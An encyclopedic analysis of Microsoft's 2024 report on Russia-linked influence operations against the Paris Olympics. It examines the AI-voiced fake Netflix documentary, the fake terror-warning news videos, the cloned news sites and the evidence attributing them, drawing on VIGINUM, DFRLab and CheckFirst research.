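# Microsoft's 2024 report on Russian AI-assisted campaigns against the Paris Olympics

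## The report, Russia's exclusion from the Games and its possible motives

Microsoft's *Russian influence efforts converge on 2024 Paris Olympic Games* (2024) is an eight-page report on covert propaganda against the Summer Olympics in Paris. The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks influence operations by states, published it on 2 June 2024, just under eight weeks before the opening ceremony. An influence operation is a covert, coordinated effort to change what a foreign public believes or does. According to MTAC, Russia-affiliated groups had aimed such operations at the Games since June 2023 to discredit the International Olympic Committee (IOC), which decides who may compete, and to make people expect violence in Paris. The groups attacked the IOC with a fake Netflix documentary, "Olympics Has Fallen", which used AI to imitate Tom Cruise's voice, and tried to frighten spectators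 with a series of fake news videos about terrorism.

Microsoft attributes the film and most of the videos to a group it calls Storm-1679. A second operation, Storm-1099, also known as "Doppelganger", specialises in cloned news websites and stepped up its attacks on the Games in the spring of 2024.

### MTAC and the "Storm" numbers

Clint Watts, a former US Army officer and FBI agent, was MTAC's general manager at the time (The Moscow Times, 2024). The team's job is to detect and disrupt foreign influence operations against democracies, according to a speaker's biography, the Council of Europe's *Clint Watts*. Watts had done similar work at Miburo, a digital analysis company that he founded and Microsoft bought in July 2022. He then led what the Milken Institute's *Clint Watts* calls the Digital Threat Analysis Center, an earlier name for the team.

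MTAC's status as of late 2026 is unclear. Microsoft still covers the subject in its annual Digital Defense Report (Microsoft, 2026), which runs to June 2026 and has a chapter on nation-state and geopolitical threats.

Microsoft names the groups it tracks after weather. A group that it attributes to the Russian state is a "Blizzard", and an established influence operation is a "Flood". "Storm" plus four digits is a temporary label for a cluster of activity that is new, unknown or still taking shape. Once a group meets certain criteria, Microsoft either gives it a permanent name or merges it into an existing group. The number doesn't indicate nationality. Storm-3358, for example, which appears in Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026), is a financially motivated criminal group. When Microsoft calls Storm-1679 "Russia-affiliated", only the adjective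 links the group to Russia. A year after the film came out, Microsoft was still using the temporary label for the group.

### Russia's standing with the IOC

The quarrel between Russia and the IOC began with doping. Evidence emerged of a state-sponsored scheme at the 2014 Winter Games, which Russia hosted in Sochi, and in 2017, after completing its investigations, the IOC formally barred Russia from the 2018 Winter Games. Maynes, Mann and Lytvynova (2026) note in *The IOC clears the way for Russian athletes to return to Olympic* that Kremlin officials have always dismissed the charges as groundless. In practice, the doping penalties limited the use of Russia's name and symbols more than the number of Russian athletes who competed. By the IOC's count, 330 athletes still competed for the Russian Olympic Committee at the Tokyo Games in 2021.

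The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to much heavier restrictions. DW's *IOC calls on federations to exclude Russia and Belarus* (2022) reports that on 28 February the IOC's executive board recommended that sports federations "not invite or allow" Russian and Belarusian athletes at international competitions. The federations run their own events, so the board could only recommend this.

Within a year the IOC was looking for a way to readmit individual athletes. The Olympic Summit, a meeting of the movement's leaders, asked for one on 9 December 2022, and the IOC executive board issued a statement on the athletes' status on 25 January 2023. The terms published by the IOC on 28 March 2023 let federations choose whether to admit Russians and Belarusians as individual neutral athletes, without flag, anthem or national colours. Federations were to exclude Russian and Belarusian teams,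 anyone who actively supported the war and anyone under contract to the military or security agencies. The board added that the terms did not apply to the Paris Games, on which it would decide later.

Relations got worse after 5 October 2023, when the Russian Olympic Committee admitted as members the sports organisations of four Ukrainian regions: Donetsk, Kherson, Luhansk and Zaporizhzhia. The IOC treated this as a violation of the territorial integrity of Ukraine's Olympic committee and suspended the Russian committee on 12 October. The suspension stopped the Russian committee's Olympic funding. Free Malaysia Today's *IOC suspends Russia’s Olympic body over Ukraine move* (2023) reports that the IOC's spokesman, Mark Adams, stressed the same day that the position on neutral athletes had not changed.

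On 8 December 2023, the IOC decided that Russians and Belarusians who qualified could compete in Paris as neutrals (DW, *IOC allows Russian athletes to take part in 2024 Olympics*, 2023). The text of the decision, which the International Canoe Federation reproduced, took its conditions from the March recommendations.

Russia's exclusion was therefore only partial. The IOC barred Russian teams and officials, the Russian flag, anthem and colours, and athletes who had military or security contracts or actively supported the war. In March 2024 it also decided that neutral athletes would not join the parade of delegations at the opening ceremony and that their medals would not count in the medal table. The IOC had commissioned a tune without words to play for neutral winners.

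Eligible individuals could still compete, but many declined. The IOC's *Individual Neutral Athletes at the Olympic Games Paris 2024* (2024) lists 36 Russians invited as of 20 July 2024, six days before the opening. Fifteen had accepted, including seven tennis players, and this figure is the best guide to how many competed. The other 21 had declined, including all ten wrestlers, nine of whom had first accepted, and all four judo athletes. The IOC's rules alone therefore do not explain the drop from 330 to fifteen.

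Most of these restrictions have since ended. On 7 July 2026 the IOC provisionally lifted the suspension, on the grounds that the Russian committee no longer counted organisations from the Ukrainian regions among its members. It also withdrew its recommended limits on Russian athletes, as it had done for Belarusians in May. It has not yet decided whether the Russian flag and anthem may appear at the Los Angeles Games in 2028. The suspension had lasted less than three years. Maynes and colleagues describe the July decision as overturning a decade-long ban, but that description combines the doping penalties with the wartime measures.

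Sports federations still set their own policies on Russian athletes, and some are in disputes over them. The Insider (2026) reported that the Court of Arbitration for Sport ordered the International Ice Hockey Federation on 30 October 2026 to readmit the Russian national team. The federation decided to appeal. The European Union is considering a visa ban on Russian athletes, which could keep them out of competitions even when the organisers would admit them.

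### Resentment at exclusion

Microsoft's analysts infer Russia's motive from timing, targets and history, without citing any order or internal document. Their main explanation is the Kremlin's growing displeasure with the IOC. This fits the choice of target well, since someone seeking revenge on the IOC would have reason to make a film accusing it of corruption.

The Russian government expressed its anger publicly. When the IOC kept neutral athletes out of the opening parade, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that the IOC had "slipped into racism and neo-Nazism". RNZ's *Olympics* (2024), a BBC story about hoax phone calls to Thomas Bach, then the IOC's president, includes her remark. The callers posed as the African Union Commission and tried to get Bach to discuss the Russian government's politicisation of sport. The IOC called the hoax a new incident in a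 Russian "disinformation and defamation campaign". It had already complained publicly about the documentary with the imitation Tom Cruise.

Microsoft's chronology is weaker support because its dates conflict. Microsoft writes that the IOC confirmed in 2023 that Russians could compete in Paris only as neutrals, and that MTAC began detecting the operations "shortly after this decision". It cites an NPR article of 9 December 2023 for the decision, but on the same page it dates the operations, and the film, from June 2023, half a year earlier. A footnote to the "shortly after" sentence cites a Reuters article of 19 October 2023, also before the decision, about Vladimir Putin's complaints of political pressure and discrimination.

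The phrase "began detecting" is unlikely to mean only that MTAC noticed the campaign late. On 7 December 2023, one day before the IOC decided on Russian participation in the Paris Games, the team had published a report about celebrity videos that Storm-1679 had obtained by deception and edited into propaganda. Microsoft wrote in June 2024 that some of those videos carried advertisements for the film.

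If an IOC decision prompted the film, it must have been an earlier one than the December decision. The suspension of October 2023 also came too late. The best candidate is the set of recommendations that the IOC issued on 28 March 2023, two to three months before the film, which included the neutral status it later applied to Paris. According to Reuters' *IOC issues recommendations for Russian athletes' return to competitions* (2023), the recommendations angered both Russia and countries that wanted the Russians kept out.

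The March recommendations are hard to treat as the trigger for two reasons. They expressly left the question of Paris open and loosened a ban that had stood for a year, so the resentment would have to be about the humiliating terms of a return. Work on the film may well have started before 28 March, too, since Microsoft stresses how much time the makers must have put into a feature-length film with computer-generated effects. In that case the provocation would be the January statement or the ban of 2022. The dates are compatible with resentment as a motive, but they do not show which decision provoked it, and the decision Microsoft names cannot have been the trigger.

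Resentment over Russia's exclusion also leaves much of the group's activity unexplained. Before it turned to the Olympics, Storm-1679 had heavily targeted Ukrainian refugees in Europe and the United States, who have no say in who competes at the Games. The group seems to have had an ongoing role in Russia's war propaganda and to have taken up the Olympics as a new theme.

### Punishing France for its support of Ukraine

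A second possible motive is the war in Ukraine, and Russia may have used the Games as an occasion to target France. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, takes this view. In DFRLab's *Russia-linked operations target Paris 2024 Olympics*, Eto Buziashvili and Valentin Chatelet write that France became a key target of two operations, Doppelganger and Matryoshka (other researchers' name for activity they equate with Storm-1679), because it supported Ukraine.

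France was also attacked on matters unrelated to sport, as we would expect if they are right. The French government believes that Russian intelligence was behind the Stars of David that appeared on walls in Paris after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. During the 2024 French legislative elections, DFRLab found Russia-linked operations impersonating news outlets and politicians. A grievance against the IOC does not explain these operations, or why Doppelganger's forgeries of the newspaper *Le Parisien* and the magazine *Le Point* accused President Emmanuel Macron of showmanship and indifference to poor households.

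The early part of the campaign fits less well with an aim of hurting France, because a campaign designed from the start for that purpose would presumably have addressed the French sooner. The film imitated an American star and an American company, and its promoters targeted social media users in the United States as well as Europe. Storm-1679 worked mainly in English, and only occasionally in French, until the spring of 2024. Microsoft saw a marked rise in French material only as the Olympic campaign intensified.

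Watts described a similar change. Shortly before the Games opened, he told RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, that past efforts had aimed to undermine the IOC's integrity. He thought the aim now was "to really create havoc or panic potentially in Paris". This was mainly a shift of emphasis, since images of graffiti threatening Israelis at the Games were already circulating in the autumn of 2023. It does suggest that the two motives belong to different stages, with anger at the IOC better explaining the summer of 2023 and hostility to France better explaining the spring of 2024. But because Paris was the host, any attempt to spoil these Games would have harmed France, whether or not those responsible cared about French policy on Ukraine.

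### A habit of attacking the Olympics

Microsoft also places the campaign in a long tradition. It argues that when the Soviet Union, and later Russia, could not take part in the Games or win them, it tried to damage their reputation. Microsoft cites three main precedents.

In 1984 the Soviet Union boycotted the Summer Games in Los Angeles. US State Department officials linked Soviet actors to leaflets that reached Olympic committees in countries including Zimbabwe, Sri Lanka and South Korea and claimed that American extremists would attack non-white competitors. In 2016 Russian hackers broke into the World Anti-Doping Agency and released private medical information about the American athletes Serena Williams, Venus Williams and Simone Biles. In 2018 the "Olympic Destroyer" cyberattack took some internal servers of the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea, offline. According to RFE/RL,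 the attackers posed as North Koreans. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, over a wider series of attacks. According to Microsoft, two of the six were charged in connection with the Pyeongchang attack.

Only Pyeongchang matches the rule as Microsoft states it, because the IOC had barred Russia from those Games. The Soviet Union chose to stay away in 1984. The 2016 leak targeted the agency that polices doping and seems best explained as retaliation over the doping scandal. Two of the three cases were also computer intrusions, which require different skills from making fake videos. The list omits the Games between 1984 and 2016, so it cannot show how often Russia had a reason to attack the Olympics but did not.

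The precedents do show that the methods were already established. The leaflets of 1984 closely resemble the material of 2024, since both used an invented threat of extremist violence to make people afraid of going to the host city. Anyone planning a campaign against Paris could have copied the earlier one, but that explains the choice of method better than the decision to target the Games. The 2028 Games in Los Angeles will be better evidence of motive than Paris was. Russia can now expect to send a full team and the host is not France, so attacks on those Games would be hard to attribute to exclusion.

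Moscow and the Russian embassy in France deny that there was any campaign, according to RFE/RL, which reports no argument supporting the denial. A government would deny a covert operation whether or not it had run one, so the denial carries little weight by itself. The case for Russian responsibility has to come from the material and the accounts that spread it.

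## The fake documentary and its imitation of Tom Cruise's voice

The earliest of that material is "Olympics Has Fallen", which Storm-1679 released in June 2023, according to Microsoft (2024), on Telegram, a messaging app on which anyone can run a public channel. The title plays on *Olympus Has Fallen*, a 2013 American action film starring Gerard Butler and Morgan Freeman. Cruise was not in that film either, but the makers put his face on a poster resembling the original.

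Accounts of the film's length differ. Microsoft calls it feature-length, and a New York Times story, which ran in The Star as *Fake news reports and videos seek to undermine the Paris Olympics* (2024), says it is an hour long. Gizmodo's *Fake Tom Cruise Movie About the Paris Olympics Tied to Russian Disinformation* probably has the best figure, 36 minutes in four nine-minute episodes, because its reporter watched the film on Telegram. That is shorter than "feature-length" implies, but still a lot of video to script and edit.

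### The script

Each episode opens with the red "N" and two-note sound that begin Netflix's own programmes. The imitation Cruise then promises to expose the IOC's executives, who he says are "slowly and painfully destroying the Olympic sports". Much of what follows accuses them of corruption and privilege, and the series also insults Thomas Bach personally. TVP World's *Russia makes fake Tom Cruise movie to trash 2024 Olympics* quotes a passage that calls Bach "a copycat of Autolycus from Hermes". Autolycus is a thief and the son of Hermes in Greek myth, so the insult makes some sense despite the faulty English.

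The documentary explains Cruise's supposed interest in sports officials through *Jerry Maguire*, the 1996 film in which he plays a sports agent who writes a long statement against dishonesty in his business. The narrator presents the series as a continuation of the character's mission. He also jokes about his own privileges, and claims that the most extravagant thing he ever demanded on a film set was a hotel suite for himself and his Scientology guide.

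Some of the accusations are true. The film covers the case of Wu Ching-kuo, the head of amateur boxing's governing body, who really was suspended over claims of financial mismanagement, and Gizmodo found news reports that supported other claims about Olympic officials. But TVP World describes the film's corruption stories as bogus. Neither outlet checked the script claim by claim, so it is unknown how much of it is true.

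### What AI did and what it did not

Microsoft identifies only the film's narration as AI-generated. The other forgery techniques it describes are older. The makers copied Netflix's opening and branding, added computer-generated special effects, and invented five-star reviews from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the BBC. The effects took more skill than copying a logo or writing a false review, but studios have made such effects for decades without generative AI, and Microsoft does not say that these makers used it for them. TVP World's phrase "a deepfake Tom Cruise" could suggest that the film also had a synthetic moving face, but Microsoft reports only that it used Cruise's image, which is much easier to copy.

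To clone a voice, a forger needs recordings of it and a speech model. Developers train the model on many hours of transcribed speech from many people until it can turn text into natural-sounding audio. Some systems then reduce the target's recordings to a set of numbers that describes the voice's pitch, timbre and accent, and generate new speech to match. Others are trained further on the target's recordings alone. A few seconds of sound can be enough for a rough likeness, and longer, cleaner recordings generally give a better one. The forger then types a script and the model produces the audio. Cruise is an easy target because four decades of his films and interviews are in circulation. Microsoft does not name the software that the documentary's makers used.

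Gizmodo's reporter found Cruise's imitated voice realistic, though stilted in places. Synthetic speech often has this weakness because a typed script contains little information about rhythm and emphasis, so the model has to supply both. At one point the sound cuts out briefly and the narrator repeats a line. Gizmodo treats this as an editing mistake, but it might equally be a fault in the generated audio, since speech models sometimes repeat words.

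The script also has signs of fakery that don't depend on who read it aloud. The narrator talks about a "hockey match", where an American would say "game". He explains that Jerry Maguire wanted justice for athletes, "which makes him extremely relatable", which sounds more like a note from a planning meeting than a line for a star. Gizmodo links "match" to Russian usage, but British speakers say it too, so we can infer little from the word except that the writer was probably not American. The clumsy English also weakly suggests that people wrote or translated the script without much help from AI, because chatbots could already produce idiomatic American prose by mid-2023.

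### From Telegram to Cameo

In the summer of 2023, Telegram channels that normally carried pro-Kremlin material began promoting the film. Their posts asked users to scan a QR code that led to a Telegram channel with the same name as the film, where they could watch it. Because a QR code is a picture, the promoters could put the link inside an image or video, and it would still work when copied to another platform. The film also had a website, and accounts that Microsoft associates with Storm-1679 advertised it on several social networks.

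The channel kept pretending that Cruise was in charge. The New Daily's *AI Tom Cruise used for Russian attack on Paris Olympics* quotes a post signed "Tom and the Netflix team", which accuses Bach of destroying copies of the site in Britain, France, Germany and other countries. The post also claims there are thousands of duplicate channels on Telegram. The forgers' number can't be trusted, but their complaint suggests that removals were causing them trouble. The channel also showed fake social media posts in which Miley Cyrus, Mike Tyson and David Beckham praised the series.

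Some of the endorsements used real footage. Cameo is a website where the public can pay celebrities to record short personal messages. Microsoft's *Russian threat actors dig in, prepare to seize on war fatigue* (December 2023) described how someone had used it to make propaganda against the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The buyer paid well-known people to record a message urging a "Vladimir" to get help for substance abuse. The celebrities evidently had no idea what the recordings were for. Pro-Russian channels then circulated edited versions as appeals to Zelensky, whom Russian officials have long falsely accused of being an addict.

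The editing was simple. The first clip, from late July 2023, had Ukrainian flag emojis, the watermark of the American celebrity news outlet TMZ, and links to a recovery centre and one of Zelensky's official pages. The Independent reported that other clips carried false watermarks to suggest that the celebrities had posted them on their own Instagram accounts, and that the makers had replaced the sound in a clip of Tyson. By late October Microsoft had counted seven videos, featuring the actors Elijah Wood, John McGinley, Dean Norris, Kate Flannery and Priscilla Presley, the musician Shavo Odadjian, and Tyson. On 17 August the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti ran an article that treated McGinley's message as a real appeal to Zelensky.

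In its December account, Microsoft attributed the clips to an "unknown" actor aligned with Russia and mentioned neither the film nor the Olympics. It first named Storm-1679 as the buyer in June 2024, when it also reported that some of the clips included advertisements for the film, with QR codes for the film's Telegram channel. Viewers would have thought that American celebrities were recommending the film. The June report cites the December one as if it had already blamed Storm-1679. Microsoft may well have learned more in the six months between the two, but it does not say why it changed its attribution, how many clips advertised the film, or which celebrities appeared in those clips.

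The promoters also used the names of French news outlets. On 6 October 2023 Olesya Loseva, a Russian television presenter, posted on Telegram what looked like screenshots of articles from *Sud Ouest*, France Bleu and *L'Essor Isère*. The articles quoted Bach as joking, when asked about bedbugs in France, that if things did not improve, "rapid itching will become an Olympic sport". Two of the screenshots included a picture with the film's title, and the one styled as *Sud Ouest* had a QR code for the Telegram channel. *False Information about the Paris Olympics*, by the Georgian fact-checking service Myth Detector, reports that none of the three outlets had any such article on its website and that Bach had not made the remark.

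The insult to the French was presumably meant to make people share the picture, and with it the advertisement. Myth Detector found the screenshots on Russian-language Facebook pages, Telegram channels and websites, which is surprising because the film is in English. The October advertising may also explain why sources date the film differently. Stone and Zuidijk (2024), in *Russian disinformation group*, say that it spread in the autumn of 2023, whereas Microsoft dates it to June. Both can be right if the makers released it in June and were still advertising it in October.

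### Who reported it first

The IOC publicly described the film on 9 November 2023, almost seven months before Microsoft's Olympic report. It said that someone had produced "an entire documentary" earlier that year with false and defamatory content and the AI-generated voice of a world-famous Hollywood actor (IOC, 2023). Social media platforms had since removed the film, which, along with a recent run of fake news posts, appeared to the IOC to belong to an organised disinformation campaign. One of the IOC's examples was a false news report with invented quotations from its representatives. The bedbug story would fit that description, but the IOC did not identify which report it meant.

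The statement did not name the film, Cruise, Netflix or Russia. Perhaps the IOC did not want to send people looking for the film. Myth Detector named the film, Cruise and Netflix in its article on the screenshots, but the article is undated, so it is unclear whether it came before the statement. By March 2024, after the hoax calls to Bach, the IOC was openly blaming Russia.

The IOC got the film taken off YouTube, but Gizmodo could still watch all of it on Telegram in June 2024. The IOC said that platforms removed the film because it was fabricated and defamatory, while Watts told RFE/RL that the Netflix logo made removal easy because it infringed a trademark. These explanations are compatible, since a complaint can rest on more than one ground. By Watts's account, the branding that was meant to make the film convincing also made it easy to remove.

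Microsoft's main addition in June 2024 was to attribute the film to Storm-1679. This allowed it to connect the film, the Cameo clips and the later videos about terrorism, which had looked like separate efforts. The report gives little evidence for the connection. It says that accounts associated with Storm-1679 promoted the film, but doesn't list the accounts or explain how Microsoft's analysts tied them to the group. Gizmodo attributes the film to both Storm-1679 and Storm-1099, but Microsoft names only Storm-1679.

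Watts also said in the July 2024 RFE/RL interview that this was the first time his team had seen such a group try to use generative AI at full scale, "across an entire piece of content". This is plausible as a statement about what one team had seen, since the team follows many such operations. The cloned voice runs through all four episodes, but the pictures, as far as Microsoft describes them, came from ordinary editing and graphics, so his claim does not mean that AI made the whole film.

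### The sequel with Elon Musk's voice

Asked about the film in the same month, the IOC's spokesman, Mark Adams, said that misinformation against the committee was "getting more and more sophisticated", according to The Moscow Times' *Olympic Chiefs Say Russian Disinformation Inevitable Ahead of Paris Games* (2024). By then a second series was already on Telegram. *Olympics Has Fallen*, by Mathur and Karnik, researchers at the security company McAfee, describes a three-part production titled "Olympics Has Fallen II: The End of Thomas Bach", which reportedly appeared on 24 June 2024. It posed as an Amazon Prime series and used a clone of Elon Musk's voice as its narrator. The makers again circulated what looked like invented praise from well-known publications.

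The sequel relied on AI for its pictures as well as its sound. Its makers took footage of Musk from a *Wall Street Journal* interview, changed the background, and used lip-sync software, which alters a speaker's mouth to fit new words. They also used image diffusion, a technique that generates pictures from random noise. The altered interview appears in a small window over the main picture, where Mathur and Karnik noticed glitches. They thought the voice was almost impossible to tell from Musk's by ear. If so, it was a better imitation than the one of Cruise a year before.

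Mathur and Karnik write that the series "seems to be" the work of the same creator. The title, the target, the false streaming brand, the cloned celebrity, the fake reviews and the use of Telegram are all similar. However, newspapers around the world had reported these details since Microsoft's report came out three weeks earlier, so an imitator could have copied them. The McAfee post contains no tracing of accounts or files that would rule this out, and it treats the series as a scam without mentioning Russia. The New York Times had also just reported that Storm-1679 appeared to have moved on to shorter videos that were easier to make. A new three-part series would have been a return to its older method, which is weak evidence against a shared creator.

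It is therefore more likely than not that the same people made both films, but this is a guess based on their resemblance. Better evidence would be that the sequel appeared on the original film's channel, or that the same accounts promoted it early. McAfee says only that the sequel came out on "a Telegram channel".

Mathur and Karnik also report that the series drew over 150,000 viewers within a week, but they do not say how they counted them. Telegram displays the number of views on a post, which is not the same as the number of people who watched an episode, and adding up the views of three episodes would count many people more than once. The post also advertises McAfee's detector for AI-generated audio, which gives the company a reason to stress how convincing the voice was and how far the series had spread, though not to invent a link with the earlier film.

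## The fake news videos about terrorism and the evidence linking them to Russia

After the film, Storm-1679 turned to much shorter material. Microsoft says the group's main technique is to make short videos that imitate reputable news outlets and post them on social media. The report presents six items about violence at the Games. Four are videos in the name of a news outlet or an intelligence agency. The others are a set of graffiti photographs and a threat video in the name of the Grey Wolves, a Turkish ultranationalist organisation.

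| Item | What it claimed | Whom Microsoft blamed | AI, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euronews clip | Parisians were buying property insurance because they expected terrorism | Storm-1679, stated as fact | Not mentioned |
| France 24 clip | Buyers had returned 24% of Olympic tickets for fear of terrorism | Storm-1679, stated as fact | Not mentioned |
| CIA video | People should stay away from the Games because of a terrorist threat | Storm-1679, stated as fact | Not mentioned |
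| DGSI video (French domestic intelligence) | The same warning | Storm-1679, stated as fact | Not mentioned |
| Graffiti photographs | Someone in Paris had painted threats against Israelis attending the Games | Accounts linked to Storm-1679 posted them | Images "likely digitally generated" |
| Grey Wolves video | Hinted at an attack like the one at Munich in 1972 | Nobody, though it "may be" part of the campaign | Not mentioned |

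The Euronews and France 24 clips report that other people are already afraid rather than predicting an attack, which makes them harder to disprove than a specific threat. The two agency videos are blunter, and the CIA or the DGSI could simply deny them. Several of the graffiti pictures, like the Grey Wolves video, referred to the 1972 Munich Games, where the Palestinian group Black September killed 11 members of the Israeli team and a West German police officer. The pictures and the video appeared in autumn 2023, soon after the Israel-Hamas war began.

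### Storm-1099's websites

Storm-1099, or Doppelganger, mostly publishes articles. French officials call the operation RRN, after its main outlet, Reliable Recent News. Microsoft also counted 15 French-language "news" sites under the group's control. The group used these sites to accuse the IOC of rampant corruption and warn of violence at the Games. Its copies of *Le Parisien* and *Le Point* carried attacks on Macron and similar warnings of violence.

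The forgers clone a newspaper's site by registering a similar domain and copying its design, then use fake social media accounts to send readers there. The address of the forged *Le Parisien* page that Microsoft cites uses the newspaper's name with a different ending and includes the date 22 April 2024. Judging by its headline, the article was about the French right rather than the Olympics.

Microsoft says that Storm-1099 increased its Olympic output "in the past two months", especially in French, but doesn't say how many articles the group published. Microsoft attributes none of the six items in the table to Storm-1099.

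### The limits of Microsoft's evidence

Microsoft's footnotes link to one post for each of the four videos. The Euronews clip was on a Telegram channel called sheyhtamir1974, the France 24 and DGSI clips were on another called belshkvarka, and the CIA video was on X. The links show that the videos existed and where at least one copy of each appeared, but not who made them. As with the film, the report doesn't list the accounts, explain the attribution or give viewing figures. Microsoft may have good reason to withhold its attribution methods, since publishing them can help the people under investigation avoid detection, but readers then have to rely on Microsoft's reputation.

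Microsoft probably published the report on 2 June from a draft written several weeks earlier, without updating it. Microsoft writes that "less than 80 days" remained until the opening of the Games, which fits the second week of May, and later that the ceremony was "just under three months" away, which fits the end of April. On 2 June the opening was 54 days away. This doesn't affect the exhibits, but the two months in which Storm-1099 increased its output were probably March and April rather than April and May.

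A Russian-language account posted the Grey Wolves video on X in November 2023, pro-Russian bots amplified it heavily, and the Israeli Olympic Committee responded to it. Microsoft makes unqualified statements about the other videos but says it lacks the information to attribute this one to a specific actor. This caution makes those statements somewhat more credible, because Microsoft evidently did not blame Storm-1679 for everything that suited Russia.

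### How the fakes spread on X

Two other investigations came out in the same month. One, by VIGINUM, the French government service that detects foreign digital interference, covered an operation that VIGINUM calls Matriochka, the French spelling of Matryoshka. According to *Matriochka* (2024), the operation had been active on X since at least September 2023 and worked in two steps. First, two or three "seeder" accounts posted a fake within minutes of each other. Then, 30 to 45 minutes later, two or three "quoter" accounts began sharing those posts in replies to journalists, fact-checkers and institutions, asking them to check whether the content was true. The quoters replied about once every 45 seconds for several hours.

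VIGINUM counted at least 90 such operations, each aimed at 50 to 150 accounts, and more than 500 different targets in all. The operators seem to have worked by hand from a fixed list, since they went through the targets in each country in the same order and made mistakes that software would be unlikely to make. One quoter pasted another quoter's text. Someone also contacted an unrelated user called "lobs", apparently mistaking the account for that of the magazine *Le Nouvel Obs*.

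The fakes that VIGINUM saw included the CIA warning from Microsoft's report and a forged notice from the city of Paris. The notice asked residents not to use their air conditioning, claiming it would emit waves that could interfere with the drones guarding Olympic sites.

### The Telegram channels and the missing link to the makers

VIGINUM found that all but one of the fakes seemed to have appeared on Russian-language Telegram channels before they reached X, and it named three of these channels: sheyhtamir1974, belshkvarka and thehandofkremlin. The first two are the channels in Microsoft's footnotes. In three examples for which VIGINUM gives both dates, the fake appeared on X two to five days after it appeared on Telegram. DFRLab also names the channel Shkvarka News, apparently the same as belshkvarka, as a frequent source of Matryoshka's material.

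The three channels seem to have different administrators, but they often published the same fake with the same Russian text and a heading presenting it as a subscriber's contribution. VIGINUM hypothesizes that third parties made the fakes and arranged for the channels to publish them together, perhaps for money. One of the three channels directs commercial enquiries to an intermediary who openly sells posts on Telegram. VIGINUM says no technical evidence yet connects Matryoshka to whoever made the content.

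Microsoft says that Storm-1679 "produced" the videos, but VIGINUM's analysis suggests that the operators on X may have been picking up material first intended for Russians and reusing it with little effort against Western targets. If so, the people who made a clip and the people who pushed it at journalists may have been different groups, and a link to a Telegram post would not distinguish between them. Guillaume Kuster, co-founder of the Finnish software company CheckFirst, however, says in its *Operation Overload* that "the same actor" fabricated everything. The choice of brands and languages partly supports his view, since a fake France 24 report with French subtitles would be an odd thing to make for Russians.

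The evidence of a connection with the Russian state is more indirect. The *Washington Post* had published leaked documents in which sheyhtamir1974 appears several times on the dashboards of a "Centre S", which may have ties to Russia's presidential administration and reportedly coordinates influence operations abroad. VIGINUM also notes that RRN circulated very similar fake videos in 2023, including two in the name of *Le Figaro*, and suggests that the same people may have made both sets. It concludes from all this that a foreign actor was probably involved. Its mandate does not include naming the sponsor of an operation, which French rules treat as a separate task.

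There is strong evidence that the fake news videos came through a coordinated network of pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, but it is much less certain who paid for them or whether a government office approved them.

### Requests to fact-checkers

The other June investigation came from CheckFirst and Reset Tech, a London non-profit that tracks disinformation. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 250 fakes from August 2023 to April 2024 and found that the people behind them were also writing to newsrooms. Twenty organisations handed over 221 emails, nearly all from Gmail accounts whose owners posed as concerned citizens. The senders typically asked recipients to "please check" a story and gave links to Telegram or X. In an email dated 15 February 2024, the sender asked about "CIA news" on the Olympics that looked true but might be fake, presumably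 the video in Microsoft's report.

The researchers found 100 X accounts contacting more than 800 organisations in over 75 countries. Their figure isn't directly comparable with VIGINUM's lower figure of 500, since Atanasova and colleagues also counted bystanders whom X tagged automatically because the original post mentioned them. They believe the operation was meant to exhaust fact-checkers and gain publicity from their corrections. When the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one sender, the sender asked whether its work could reach as many people as possible.

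Of the more than 150 videos that Atanasova and colleagues studied, 18 were about the Paris Games and 92 were about Ukraine. Six of 53 graffiti images were about the Games. The Games were a secondary theme for most of the period after the summer of 2023, although Microsoft calls them one of Storm-1679's "primary objectives" since then. Atanasova and colleagues saw a sharp increase in French-language Olympic material only in March and April 2024.

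One forensic test did find shared control on Telegram. When someone posts an image that is already on Telegram's servers, the service reuses the stored file, which retains a trace of the account that first uploaded it. The researchers found that three channels had posted the same stored graffiti image within one second of each other, about fifteen seconds after it was first uploaded. One person or program could evidently post to all three. The method cannot identify that person, and the researchers admit it is not completely accurate.

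The emails' timing is weaker evidence and does little to locate the senders. The emails came from Monday to Friday and, according to Atanasova and colleagues, stopped on 9 and 10 May 2024 for the Ascension weekend, a holiday in much of Europe. But 9 May is also Victory Day in Russia, and the researchers date one emailed fake to that day.

### The graffiti and the Grey Wolves video

The best-known graffiti pictures show two hands passing a gun above the logos of the Munich and Paris Games, supposedly on a wall in the rue Buffon, 750 metres from the Grand Mosque of Paris. VIGINUM returned to the pictures after the Games in its *Synthèse de la menace informationnelle ayant visé les Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2024), which reported that nobody had been able to show they were authentic and that the inauthentic accounts amplifying them included some belonging to RRN. Microsoft had linked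 the accounts that posted them to Storm-1679. Both can be right, since one group may have posted the pictures and the other spread them, but the overlap shows how hard the two operations are to separate.

Hannes Mareen, an image forensics researcher at Ghent University, tested the graffiti images for Atanasova and colleagues with software that detects areas whose fine texture differs from the rest of a photograph. He found signs of forgery in 42 of the 53, moderate to strong in 32 and weak in ten. Four of the files, dated 9 November 2023, show threats of terrorism at the Olympics and are very probably the set that Microsoft described. One of these gave a moderate indication of forgery, another gave a weak one, a third triggered only some of the older detection methods, and the fourth showed nothing. Social media compression erases the traces that such tools need, so a clean result doesn't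 prove that the graffiti was real.

Mareen also doubted that AI had made the designs, because the lettering and perspective were too consistent for the image generators of the time and one picture, which mocked the water quality of the Seine, copied the three-eyed fish from *The Simpsons*. He thought it more likely that a designer had drawn the graffiti on a computer and blended it into photographs of real walls. This was informed speculation, and the argument about lettering would be weaker for newer generators. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that Microsoft's phrase "digitally generated" means "AI-generated".

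VIGINUM reports that Telegram channels affiliated with Russia's online influence apparatus spread the threat in the Grey Wolves video, and that the Grey Wolves never claimed it. This goes a little further than Microsoft's account and strengthens the case that the video was a false flag, but it does not identify who made it. Matryoshka used the same tactic a few months later, when its accounts spread a video on 7 February 2024 in which a French far-right student group seemed to threaten to burn down the Bank of France. However, other Russian groups also made false flags. VIGINUM notes that Microsoft attributed a fake Hamas threat in July 2024 to another operation, Storm-1516. Microsoft's decision to leave the Grey Wolves video unattributed therefore still looks right.

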